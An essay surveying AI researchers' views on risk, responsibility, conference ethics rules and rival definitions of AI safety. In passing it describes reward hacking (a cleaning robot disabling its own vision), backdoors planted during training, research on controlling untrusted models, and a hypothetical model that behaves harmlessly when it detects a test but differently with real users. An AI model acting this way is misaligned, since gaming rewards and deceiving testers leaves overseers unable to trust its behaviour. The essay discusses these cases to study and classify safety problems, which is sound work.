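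Grace defended her survey in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which compares it with the first report on the London survey. About 15% of the people she contacted took part, compared with 4% for the London survey. Her invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, which gave people worried about extinction little extra reason to reply. She paid respondents $50 each and compared them with people who had not replied. For example, women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate, but they were only around a tenth of the people invited. She also complains that the London team's choice of whom to survey was not transparent. This is hard to sustain because the team's 2026 paper gives the four arXiv categories, the dates and the number of authors.

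Her strongest evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so campaigners cannot have produced that figure by flooding the survey. But the estimate is less impressive if people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as respondents overall. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or slightly higher figures.

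AI Impacts concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent and that it is unclear what disasters they have in mind. Some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction. A headline saying that researchers see a 5% risk of extinction overstates the finding, because the question also covered permanent disempowerment.

The low London response rate matters only if those who replied had different worries from those who did not. If people whose main worry was existential risk were a third as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be almost 10%, about level with malicious use but well below all the answers about bad or careless use combined. Existential risk would be the field's leading worry only if the response bias were extreme. The two teams also surveyed different populations. London's list included scientists from other fields who only applied AI tools, while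 Grace's respondents had all published at leading AI venues.

### Optimists who want more safety research

Most researchers are hopeful about AI. In the London survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. In Grace's survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

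Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) found the same mixture when they grouped people by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. As O'Donovan and colleagues report, 40.9% of the 2,352 AI scientists saw a lot of both, compared with 21.2% of the public. Only 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% preferred designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to pursuing AGI directly. Many engineers could accept that as a description of their work without calling it safety.

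Large majorities have also told surveyors that safety research should have higher priority. To test whether this depended on what the term covered, Grace's team gave half of the respondents an extra example of safety research, about bias in AI. The extra example made no difference. Perhaps researchers count work on bias as safety, or perhaps they support anything called "safety" and pay little attention to the examples.

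Specialists have clearer preferences about which research to fund. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 515 researchers to rate areas of technical work on "AI reliability and security", and 53 did so. The 105 areas included alignment, interpretability and the control of untrusted models, which many researchers would call safety. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance, meaning how far solving its problems would reduce the risk of AI causing over 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. They also scored it for tractability, meaning how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. The team multiplied the two average scores to rank the areas.

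Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, with 5.00 for importance, 4.25 for tractability and a product of 21.25. Tests for dangerous abilities, including help with chemical and biological weapons, deception and hacking, also scored well. Much of the work on protecting AI systems from attackers scored high for importance but low for tractability, such as controlling access to a model, which scored 4.75 and 2.75. Only four people rated access control, and only three rated the importance of forecasting, so the exact order means very little. The gap between importance and tractability is more believable because it appeared in several areas of security. Few researchers in the London survey named security as their greatest worry, but the specialists who rated this work thought it important and too big for a small grant.

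### Who should answer for the harm

Two thirds of the London respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should "be held responsible" for their effects. O'Donovan and colleagues found this surprising, because scientists have often passed responsibility for a technology on to its users. The statement doesn't specify whether the creators are individual programmers or their employers, or whether being responsible means paying damages or feeling guilty. A university theorist could therefore agree with it while thinking only of companies such as Google.

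The written answers suggest a different view, since many of them see the danger in what happens after a system leaves the laboratory. The team sees some evidence that researchers believe in a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for their research and society for how people use it. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the first report on the same survey, supports this reading. It finds that researchers want to involve the public "downstream, not upstream", meaning in decisions about how AI is used rather than what to develop. It also finds that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for safe use.

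These views are compatible up to a point. Someone can fear drunk drivers and still expect carmakers to pay for faulty brakes. Responsibility is harder to assign when the design makes misuse easy, as with a voice-cloning tool that requires no proof of consent. The London questions don't show whether researchers would blame the fraudster who used such a tool, the company that made it or the scientists who published the method.

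Most of the London respondents thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Only a quarter would let AI companies train models on any publicly available text or images. University researchers (47%) and company researchers (43%) were almost equally likely to say companies should need the creator's explicit permission.

In autumn 2019, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should review the ethics of machine-learning work before publication. Asked about weapons that can kill without human control, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on them, and 31% of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation took up such work. Surely fewer would actually resign, since saying so in a survey has no consequences.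 But these answers do not fit a strict division of moral labour, because researchers who left all decisions about use to society would have no reason to resign over a particular use.

The same researchers trusted scientific associations and international bodies more than they trusted governments or armies. O'Donovan and colleagues note that a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts found that the experts, like the public, wanted more regulation.

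In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) divided responsibility into three parts: who can deal with a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Their panel of 272 AI experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues argue that this split weakens the incentive to act, because those who could prevent the harm would not suffer most from it.

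### What has changed since 2024

The London answers date from the summer of 2024, and AI has advanced a lot since then. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results when Grace defended her method in October 2025.

The expert panel gave its judgements in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can revise their own. The panel put the chance of catastrophe over the next five years, without new safeguards, at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks it considered. These numbers are not comparable with Grace's 5% because Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a bad financial crash could cost that much without killing anybody.

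The five most severe risks were false information, dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, the concentration of power, and weapons and cyberattacks. False information had also been near the top of the London answers. The panel's list separates harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon from harm that could also come from an accident or from a system with the wrong goals. London's categories of malicious use and existential risk make roughly the same distinction.

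Researchers may also have become more supportive of slowing AI development. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 39% said faster progress would. Part of the apparent change may come from the wording, because the newer question was about the most advanced models and Grace's was about AI in general.

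In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace, arguing that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. A petition is weaker evidence of general opinion than a survey, because it leaves out everyone who read it and chose not to sign, but this one is better evidence about responsibility because the signatories work for the companies that build these systems.

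## What researchers think they owe society, and what conferences require

A computer scientist who publishes a program that recognises people by their walk could owe society three things. The first is honest research, such as accurately reporting how often the program identifies the wrong person. The second is foresight, which means considering before publication that police might use the program on a crowd of protesters. The third is answering for harm, by explaining, apologising or paying compensation if police arrest someone who wasn't at the protest.

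Two thirds of the researchers in the London survey said that the creators of AI should be held responsible for its effects, but their answers don't show which of these duties they had in mind. Researchers who were interviewed accept the duty to do honest research almost without question. They say it is good to think ahead about the effects of their work but seldom do it, and they disagree about whether they should answer for harm.

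### Honest research

In *Academic machine learning researchers' ethical perspectives on algorithm development for health care*, Kasun, Ryan and colleagues interviewed ten academics who build machine-learning tools for medicine. All ten thought developing an algorithm was ethically significant. Their concerns included how to choose and label data, how far anyone can reduce bias, which numerical target to optimize, and whether others could reproduce the results.

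Most of these worries are about the quality of the research. In medicine, research quality is nearly an ethical question, since a model trained on wrongly labelled scans can miss a tumour. But ten people in one specialty can't represent the whole field, and Kasun and colleagues suggest that standards of integrity and justice may be higher in medicine than in other industries that use machine learning.

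*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reports on 21 interviews from early 2021 with scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, where the range of work was wider. The interviewers gave each person a summary of the Australian government's eight ethics principles and asked about the three or four that mattered most to their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, accountability in 13 and fairness in 10. Only three people talked about "human-centred values", the principle that covers human rights, diversity and people's freedom to make their own choices.

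One interviewee said "the only bad thing" for researchers was publishing a paper whose results nobody could reproduce. Asked about systems already in use, the same person said developers could not control whether a system still worked in ten years and "shouldn't really care about it". Another argued nobody has to answer for outcomes while a project is still in research and development. But a third thought the creator of a technology was as responsible for what happens as the people who decide how to use it. That person also made the remark about the drone's off switch in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, so the two papers share some evidence.

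### Foresight, in principle

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities. Nine worked mainly in AI, and all of them did applied research that could end up in public use. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work from start to finish, but none did so as a regular part of their own research. Ten admitted they didn't spend enough time thinking about such consequences, and four said they spent none.

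Of the 20 researchers, 18 had already seen their own work have effects they did not intend. One PhD student changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project. Another put a prototype online, expecting hardly anyone to try it, and the public sent in more than a million inputs that exposed its faults.

The finding that nobody looks ahead is slightly too strong. A PhD student in the same study recalled an adviser who turned down an idea because people could misuse it. But the interviewees had no routine for looking ahead, and none of them used the brainstorming tools that other researchers have designed for this purpose.

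Do and colleagues also note that the word "unintended" covers effects people foresaw as well as effects nobody expected, and that critics think it helps people avoid responsibility for harm they could easily have predicted. One of their interviewees had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. That effect is hard to call unintended, since the interviewee explained that "that is kind of why they were funding us".

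### Reasons for passing responsibility on

Some people pass responsibility on by saying that methods are neutral. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) give the clearest examples in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, for which they interviewed 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, some of them twice. They recruited through LinkedIn events, and only about one in six interviewees was a researcher, so the findings apply more to industry than to universities. One man described AI as a collection of methods with no "moral component", which a government could use to track dissidents and a biologist to count whales. More often, interviewees blamed the data. One developer rejected this excuse and said that he and his colleagues couldn't "blindly close our eyes" to what they fed into a system.

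Neutrality is a reasonable defence for a general method, such as a faster way to train any model. The defence is much weaker for a program that recognises people by their walk, because almost every use of it involves identifying someone.

A more common reason among academics is that their work is far from being used. Several of the computer scientists who spoke to Do and colleagues said their work would lead only to further research. A language researcher thought that anyone wanting to produce fake news in bulk would choose a different model. But none of them could say how close to use a project would have to be before researchers needed to think about its consequences, and nine of the 20 had already released something to the public.

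Distance also came up in *As an individual, I suppose you can't really do much* (2025), a King's College London study of energy use based on interviews with machine-learning practitioners from universities and companies. Cooper, reporting on the study for BCS, the British professional body for computing, says there were 23 interviewees. Many of them described their own models as small and thought large technology companies were the real culprits. One small model probably does use little electricity, but if everyone who trains one makes this argument, nobody is responsible for the total.

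Researchers also lack time. They told Do and colleagues that universities reward publications, and that stopping to consider consequences slows them down. One professor complained that people in machine learning can start a project and have a paper written within three months. In the King's study, one participant said that sustainability was "not a metric of performance", which gives researchers a reason to ignore it if papers are accepted for performance.

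Lack of power is the most sympathetic reason, at least when a junior researcher gives it. A PhD student in the King's study imagined refusing to use the university's supercomputer "because I feel bad for the penguins in the Antarctic", and doubted that this would impress the supervisor. *Uncomfortable Knowledge* (2026) draws on interviews with 35 PhD researchers who use AI to study the environment. It concludes that they know about AI's environmental impact, but that nobody has the authority to address it or is accountable for it.

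Professors have more power, but they don't always use it. Several PhD students told Do and colleagues that they relied on their advisers to spot possible harms, while several professors assumed that students had learned to do this in ethics classes. Others mistakenly relied on the university board that approves research on human subjects. US rules prevent these boards from considering how the findings might affect society at large. A board would ask whether the people who walked past the camera had consented, but it wouldn't consider the effects on the protesters.

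All these studies are small, and people who agree to an interview about ethics or the climate probably care more than their colleagues do, so the interviews can't show how common each excuse is. But the people in the King's study were unusually motivated and still treated sustainability as a "nice-to-have", which shows that concern alone isn't enough.

### Promises nobody has to defend

Many of these researchers doubt that their work will affect anybody, but people in their field often promise in their papers that theirs will. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) call such promises "social claims", statements about the benefits a method will bring or what it will do in practice.

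1. Machine-learning papers make social claims, either openly or by implication. One paper on face recognition, for example, described the technology as "convenient and non-intrusive".
2. These claims are valuable to the people who make them. They help researchers win grants and influence, and later papers cite them as if somebody had proved them.
3. The usual evidence doesn't support them. Researchers mostly test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers, and a high score doesn't show that a model will work in a police station. A face-recognition error led to the false arrest of an American, Robert Williams.
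4. Nobody can make researchers defend the claims. Accountability requires a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences, and no such forum connects researchers with the people their methods affect.
5. Other people bear the cost. Regulators, journalists and the communities concerned must learn how the technology works to find out what went wrong, while few researchers have to learn anything about them.

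Kou and colleagues conclude that authors should state their social claims and defend them with evidence, as they already do with technical ones. They call any part of the research system that resists this kind of scrutiny a "dead zone", adapting a phrase the anthropologist David Graeber used about bureaucracy.

The examples make the premise about weak evidence convincing, although the paper doesn't count how many studies make unsupported claims. It makes an exception for a long-running conference on AI applications already in use, where authors usually offer more varied evidence. The premise about accountability is overstated in one respect. Kou and colleagues describe impact statements and ethics checklists as recommended but not required, whereas NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. The main point still holds, because an author can fill in a compulsory form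 without giving a good answer.

Many scientists would reply that people doing basic research cannot foresee its uses. Somebody who finds a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, for example, can't list everything that people will calculate with it. Kou and colleagues respond that social pressure can improve science, and give the example of AIDS activists in the 1980s who objected to drug trials whose patients were all very similar. Scientists then developed a second valid approach that was closer to ordinary medical practice. The example doesn't answer the objection, because the people who designed those trials knew what the trials were for.

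A better answer to the objection is that an author who can't foresee bad uses can't foresee good ones either, and so shouldn't promise them in the introduction. On this argument, researchers have to defend only what they have claimed, so they should claim less when they are uncertain about the future.

Kou and colleagues argue that deleting the promises would not free authors from this obligation, because funders, reviewers and the public would still assume that the work was useful. They are probably right about funders, but it is hard to see how an author could defend a claim that only the reader has made. Their argument is therefore strong against a paper on recognising people by their walk that promises safer streets, but weak against a theorem that comes with no promises. Even in the first case, it supports honesty about benefits more firmly than answering for harm, because Kou and colleagues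 leave tracing harm back to particular claims for later.

### The impact statements of 2020

NeurIPS organisers had already told authors in 2020 to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, "including possible societal consequences—both positive and negative", according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). The statement did not count towards the page limit. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) reports that authors got little official guidance, although there was a note for theorists who saw no foreseeable effect on society.

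The organisers did not reject papers for a poor statement alone. Reviewers could flag papers on ethical grounds, and the organisers sent the thirteen flagged papers that had strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analysed the statements from all the papers at that conference. The statements averaged 169 words, about seven sentences, and the longest exceeded 4,000 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by calling the requirement "not applicable". Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were common topics, so authors discussed familiar concerns from both ethics and safety together as impacts.

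A statement's length is a poor measure of the thought behind it, since one honest sentence may be enough for a theorem and a long statement may be mostly praise for the method. The omissions are more revealing. Two analyses cited by Do and colleagues found that authors rarely said who should prevent the harms they described, and that those who did usually called on somebody else to act.

Several of the computer scientists interviewed thought impact statements were superficial. One objected that the requirement makes people think about consequences when they write the paper, not when they design the study. By the time they write it, researchers have usually spent months on the project and have a strong reason to find it harmless. Another interviewee doubted that reviewers paid serious attention to the statements when deciding which papers to accept.

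Ethics statements also draw complaints outside the big conferences. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) reviewed recent papers on AI and music and found that many had no statement, while others had one that didn't discuss the ethical implications of the work. It recommends asking for the statement a week before the paper is due, which might discourage authors from adding it in the last hour but still wouldn't get them to consider ethics when they design the research.

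### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS soon replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. The current version covers reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society, and authors attach it to the end of the paper. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* objects that a long checklist makes ethics look like bureaucracy. That may be true, but at least every author now answers the same questions, whereas authors in 2020 could choose which harms to mention.

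NeurIPS divides the subject between two codes. Its code of ethics covers harm caused by the research process and effects on society and the environment. A separate code of conduct covers plagiarism, fraud and reproducibility. NeurIPS therefore treats foreseeing consequences as a matter of ethics and honest research mostly as a matter of conduct, although its checklist covers both.

Ethics reviewers examine papers that need further attention, advise the organisers on risks and suggest how authors can reduce them. In its call for reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes this process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and reserves rejection for rare and gross violations of the code. When the conference rejected papers on these grounds, it gave their authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. According to figures cited by Kou and colleagues, 3.77% of submissions were flagged for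 ethics review in 2023. Because the review takes place before publication, it can encourage foresight but can't hold anyone accountable for what happens later.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) work under similar rules. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for several language conferences, based its checklist largely on the 2021 version from NeurIPS. It calls this a "responsible NLP research" checklist and includes reproducibility under that name. It also expects authors to discuss limitations and possible effects on society in the paper itself.

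Some security conferences have more specific ethics rules. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compares the 2026 rules at six of them, and all six can reject papers that break the rules. USENIX Security requires a separate ethics section in which authors identify the people their work affects, weigh benefits against harms and explain how they reduced the harms. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also requires an ethics section but is less strict about its contents.

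None of the six requires every author to discuss misuse, which is surprising in a field that publishes attacks. Four require or encourage authors, in some circumstances, to warn a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it. For a researcher with a new chatbot jailbreak, warning the maker is a more practical way of anticipating harm than writing a paragraph about society, because the researcher knows who is at risk and whom to contact.

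### Responsibility as good science

Because researchers already accept a duty to do honest research, some reformers want to count more of their other responsibilities as part of that duty. In *Rigor in AI*, a 2025 NeurIPS position paper, Olteanu, Blodgett and others argued that AI work needs a broader idea of rigour, informed by responsible AI. They divided rigour into six kinds, including rigour in how researchers report their work. Kou and colleagues similarly ask authors to treat promises of social benefit as claims that need evidence.

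This approach is attractive because reviewers know how to reject bad science, while many feel unqualified to judge ethics. Its weakness is that good science can be harmful. Researchers can define their terms, share their code and report every error, and still give a government a better way to track dissidents. Rigour helps curb exaggerated claims of benefit, but researchers also have to anticipate the harm from methods that work exactly as described.

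Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues propose applying the same idea to safety in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026). They focus on claims that a very capable model is safe enough to release, has adequate safeguards or falls below some threshold of danger. They argue that the most important claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check. A paper on recognising objects in photographs usually comes with code and a public test set, but a company that says its model gives no serious help to people building biological weapons may publish neither the questions it asked the model nor the score it would have considered dangerous.

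The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, or 10^26, the threshold in a Californian law. They would also apply to a paper on a smaller model if it reported any test for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction, hacking without human help, copying itself or deceiving people strategically. Authors would list every safety claim, say exactly which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three levels of disclosure:

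- **Public.** Authors release the test questions, code and scoring rules, and can make the claim at full strength.
- **Controlled.** If publication would be dangerous, a small confidential panel checks the material. Authors can still make a strong claim, with qualifications.
- **Restricted.** If even a panel can't see the material, authors can mention the result as background but can't use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

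The restricted level is the best part of the proposal because it doesn't force anyone to publish instructions for making a weapon, but still requires authors who withhold details to draw a weaker conclusion. It is less clear which claims the rules cover. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude a test score unless authors used it to argue that a model was safe enough, yet one of their examples of a safety claim is that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. Authors could avoid some of the rules by reporting only the score and letting readers infer that the model is safe.

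The plan would start by adding five questions to the NeurIPS checklist. In the second year, a panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI institutes would examine at most five papers. The third year would add labels on published papers and penalties for authors who broke the rules. Coakley and colleagues' results on earlier checklists are a reason not to expect much from the added questions, but the panel and the penalties would give authors a stronger incentive to comply.

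Companies could also avoid the rules by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review and that regulators give it weight. Both may be true, but the reports that accompany new models do not go through NeurIPS. University researchers would find the rules harder to avoid. A group that tests a closed model over the internet may not know exactly which version it used. Only the company could identify the version, and without that information the group would have to weaken its claim.

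## Competing definitions of AI safety

Rules about safety claims, such as the rules proposed for NeurIPS, work only if authors and reviewers agree on what counts as a safety claim. Researchers use "AI safety" to mean at least four things: preventing accidents in learning systems, preventing catastrophes from highly capable systems, preventing any harm from AI, or keeping a whole system safe where people use it.

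### Preventing accidents

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the accident conception its best-known form. An accident, in their sense, happens when a designer has some objective in mind and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, may have had the right one but found it too expensive to check often, or may have trained the system badly. They describe five research problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

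- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot must bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, although nobody has time to check every item.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot pushes a wet mop into an electrical socket.
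- Robustness to distributional shift: the robot learned its job in a factory, and its harsh chemicals damage an office.

These problems are specific enough to test solutions against. One way to prevent side effects is to penalise the robot for how much the room differs from its starting state. But a robot trained this way would also resist changes that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, though "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

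Amodei and colleagues supported work on the related problems of privacy, fairness, security and deliberate abuse, but did not cover them. They also thought researchers could discuss accidents without bringing in superintelligent machines. CSET's definition similarly refers to the causes of "unintended behavior" in machine-learning systems.

### How attackers became a safety problem

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) redrew this boundary, dividing the field into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (finding them), alignment (steering the system) and systemic safety (reducing dangers in the system's surroundings). Two of its co-authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, were among the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* five years earlier.

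Several items on this list involve attackers. Robustness includes withstanding inputs designed to fool a model. Monitoring includes spotting malicious users and finding backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants during training. A face-recognition lock with a backdoor might work normally until someone wears a particular piece of jewellery. Systemic safety includes using machine learning to defend ordinary software, because a hacker who controls that software may be able to control the AI system connected to it.

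There is a good technical reason to treat attacks and accidents together. Developers often train one model to maximise a score from a second model, which stands in for human judgement. Training then favours any behaviour that exploits the scoring model's mistakes, much as an attacker would. A scoring model that resists attack should therefore also be harder for the first model to exploit when nobody intended it to.

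*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also describes the 2021 agenda as wider than the 2016 one, citing its attention to monitoring and systemic effects. But in the 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues still treated privacy and fairness as related research rather than part of the agenda, and they emphasised "long-term and long-tail risks", meaning distant dangers and rare, extreme events.

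### Preventing catastrophe

Under the catastrophe conception, AI safety means only or mainly preventing future, highly capable systems from causing disasters such as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini collect examples of this usage. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described the "AI safety problem" as the possibility that sufficiently advanced systems could threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced "AGI safety" through the worry that people might build agents more intelligent than themselves whose goals conflict with human goals.

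Some of these passages may explain why people entered the field rather than what they think it covers. Someone can work on safety out of fear of extinction and still agree that a car with faulty software is unsafe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini interpret Ngo's "AGI safety" as another name for the whole field, but he could have meant only part of it.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) avoided this ambiguity by using the term "existential safety". They acknowledged that they were neglecting many other safety and social issues, and did not argue that existential safety should override other ethical priorities.

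### Preventing any harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. They set no minimum severity for the harm, so a project to reduce insulting chatbot replies qualifies, as does one to prevent people from using AI to engineer viruses.

The definition still excludes some research. A philosopher who asks whether a government has the right to let an algorithm decide benefit claims is studying legitimacy rather than harm. Explaining a decision to a rejected applicant may also fall outside safety if the purpose is to show respect or let the applicant challenge the result.

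Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition best explains what existing safety research has in common, and which would do most to reduce harm. They argue that a definition limited to catastrophes explains existing research poorly, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on present models. Such a definition also separates problems that have the same cause. For example, chatbots produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained both.

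Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reach a similar conclusion in *AI Safety for Everyone* by reviewing published research. They searched two databases in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed the 2,783 results to 383 papers. They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noisy or unusual data, followed by poor monitoring of systems. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which covers the few papers that directly discuss existential risk.

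They argue that equating safety with preventing extinction can exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general. They do not want research on existential risk to stop.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's search terms partly explain their result. They searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", while Septiandri and colleagues dropped "safety" and "robustness" from their search as too general. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive. Their review is therefore good evidence that many people work on the reliability of present systems for safety reasons, though weaker evidence that those people would call their field AI safety.

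### The safety of a whole system

Engineers who work on aircraft and reactors defined safety long before machine-learning researchers needed a definition. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines it as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a harmful or undesirable way, usually to protect lives, nature or property. She distinguishes safety from alignment because a system can cause harm while doing exactly what people want. For example, a delivery drone can follow its instructions perfectly and still hit a child who runs into the landing area.

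Khlaaf also objects to defining safety as preventing accidents. Safety engineers start from hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm, because it is often hard to tell how any single failure relates to an accident.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety belongs to the whole system of software, operators, users and working rules, so a model cannot be called safe on its own. He takes this idea from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. He also distinguishes safety from reliability. A face-recognition system's accuracy can make it dangerous if a government uses it to persecute a minority. A flight can be safe even when the weather forecast is unreliable, because pilots have live measurements and are trained for sudden changes.

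*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) tested three of the 2016 problems against real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The human operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car did not distinguish a white lorry from the sky, and the driver had come to rely on the automation. A human could have taken over in both cars, so a better override switch would not have solved either problem.

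Researchers in this tradition also ask how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes how the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. He thought engineers should measure such risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI has no agreed limits of this kind, and that developers have set their own instead. The paper calls the resulting change in vocabulary "safety revisionism".

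The whole-system conception is compatible with a broad view of harm, since it mainly concerns where to look for its causes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject a stricter version that would count only research using engineering methods as AI safety, because it would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power. Their objection does not refute Khlaaf or Dobbe, who are explaining what makes a system safe rather than who counts as a safety researcher.

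### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for a shared scientific account of these dangers after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of the resulting *International AI Safety Report*, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It covers general-purpose AI and divides the risks into three groups:

- Malicious use covers criminal content such as scams and fake intimate images, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
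- Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of human control.
- Systemic risks come from widespread use, and include lost jobs and people's weakening ability to think and choose for themselves. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for the danger of large-scale harm from certain general-purpose models.

The 2025 edition's glossary defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Its examples were giving users dangerous information, being used for "nefarious purposes" and having expensive malfunctions in high-stakes settings. Dobbe objects that this definition focuses on the model's outputs. The same glossary described a system as models combined with parts such as filters and a user interface, which leaves out the people who operate it.

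In the 2026 edition, safety includes much of what other researchers call security. For example, a criminal's use of AI to break into a bank is classed as a malicious-use risk. The Bletchley Declaration, which the governments issued at the summit, also named cybersecurity among the "particular safety risks" of the most advanced AI.

The report's scope has narrowed since 2025, when it treated bias as a malfunction and also covered privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues now concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reason that analysis is most useful where evidence is thinnest, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, will cover the broader concerns. The report still covers much more than catastrophe, including job losses and loneliness among users of companion apps. But an official who relied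 on it to learn what AI safety involves would find no section on bias.

### Three cases

Suppose a company ranks job applicants with a model that learned from the company's past hiring to mark women down. Another company's self-driving car, trained in a warm climate, fails to see a pedestrian in snow. A third company's model gives harmless answers when it detects a test but behaves differently with real users. The table applies each conception to these cases.

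| AI safety means preventing... | Biased hiring model | Car that fails in snow | Model that deceives its testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Disputed | Yes | Yes, if nobody intended it |
| Catastrophe | No | No | Yes, if it could hide a catastrophic danger |
| Any harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm from a whole system in use | Yes | Yes | Yes, once people use it |

The hiring model is the hardest case to classify as an accident. It fits the 2016 definition if the company wanted the best applicants but got unfair rankings because of poor training data. However, Amodei and colleagues listed fairness as a separate problem, while noting that such topics can overlap with accidents. Someone who looks at the whole system would also ask whether recruiters can overrule the ranking and whether anyone checks who gets interviews.

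A self-driving car that meets road conditions unlike those in its training data is a standard example of distributional shift. If p₀ is the distribution of training conditions and p\* is the distribution on the road, one remedy is to weight each training image x by p\*(x)/p₀(x), so that images more common on the road than in training count for more. This assumes that the correct answer for a given image is the same in both settings. If snow was very rare in training, the few snowy images get very large weights and dominate the result. If there was no snow at all, there are no snowy images to reweight. Amodei and colleagues therefore also want models that can tell when they are performing badly and act cautiously or ask for help.

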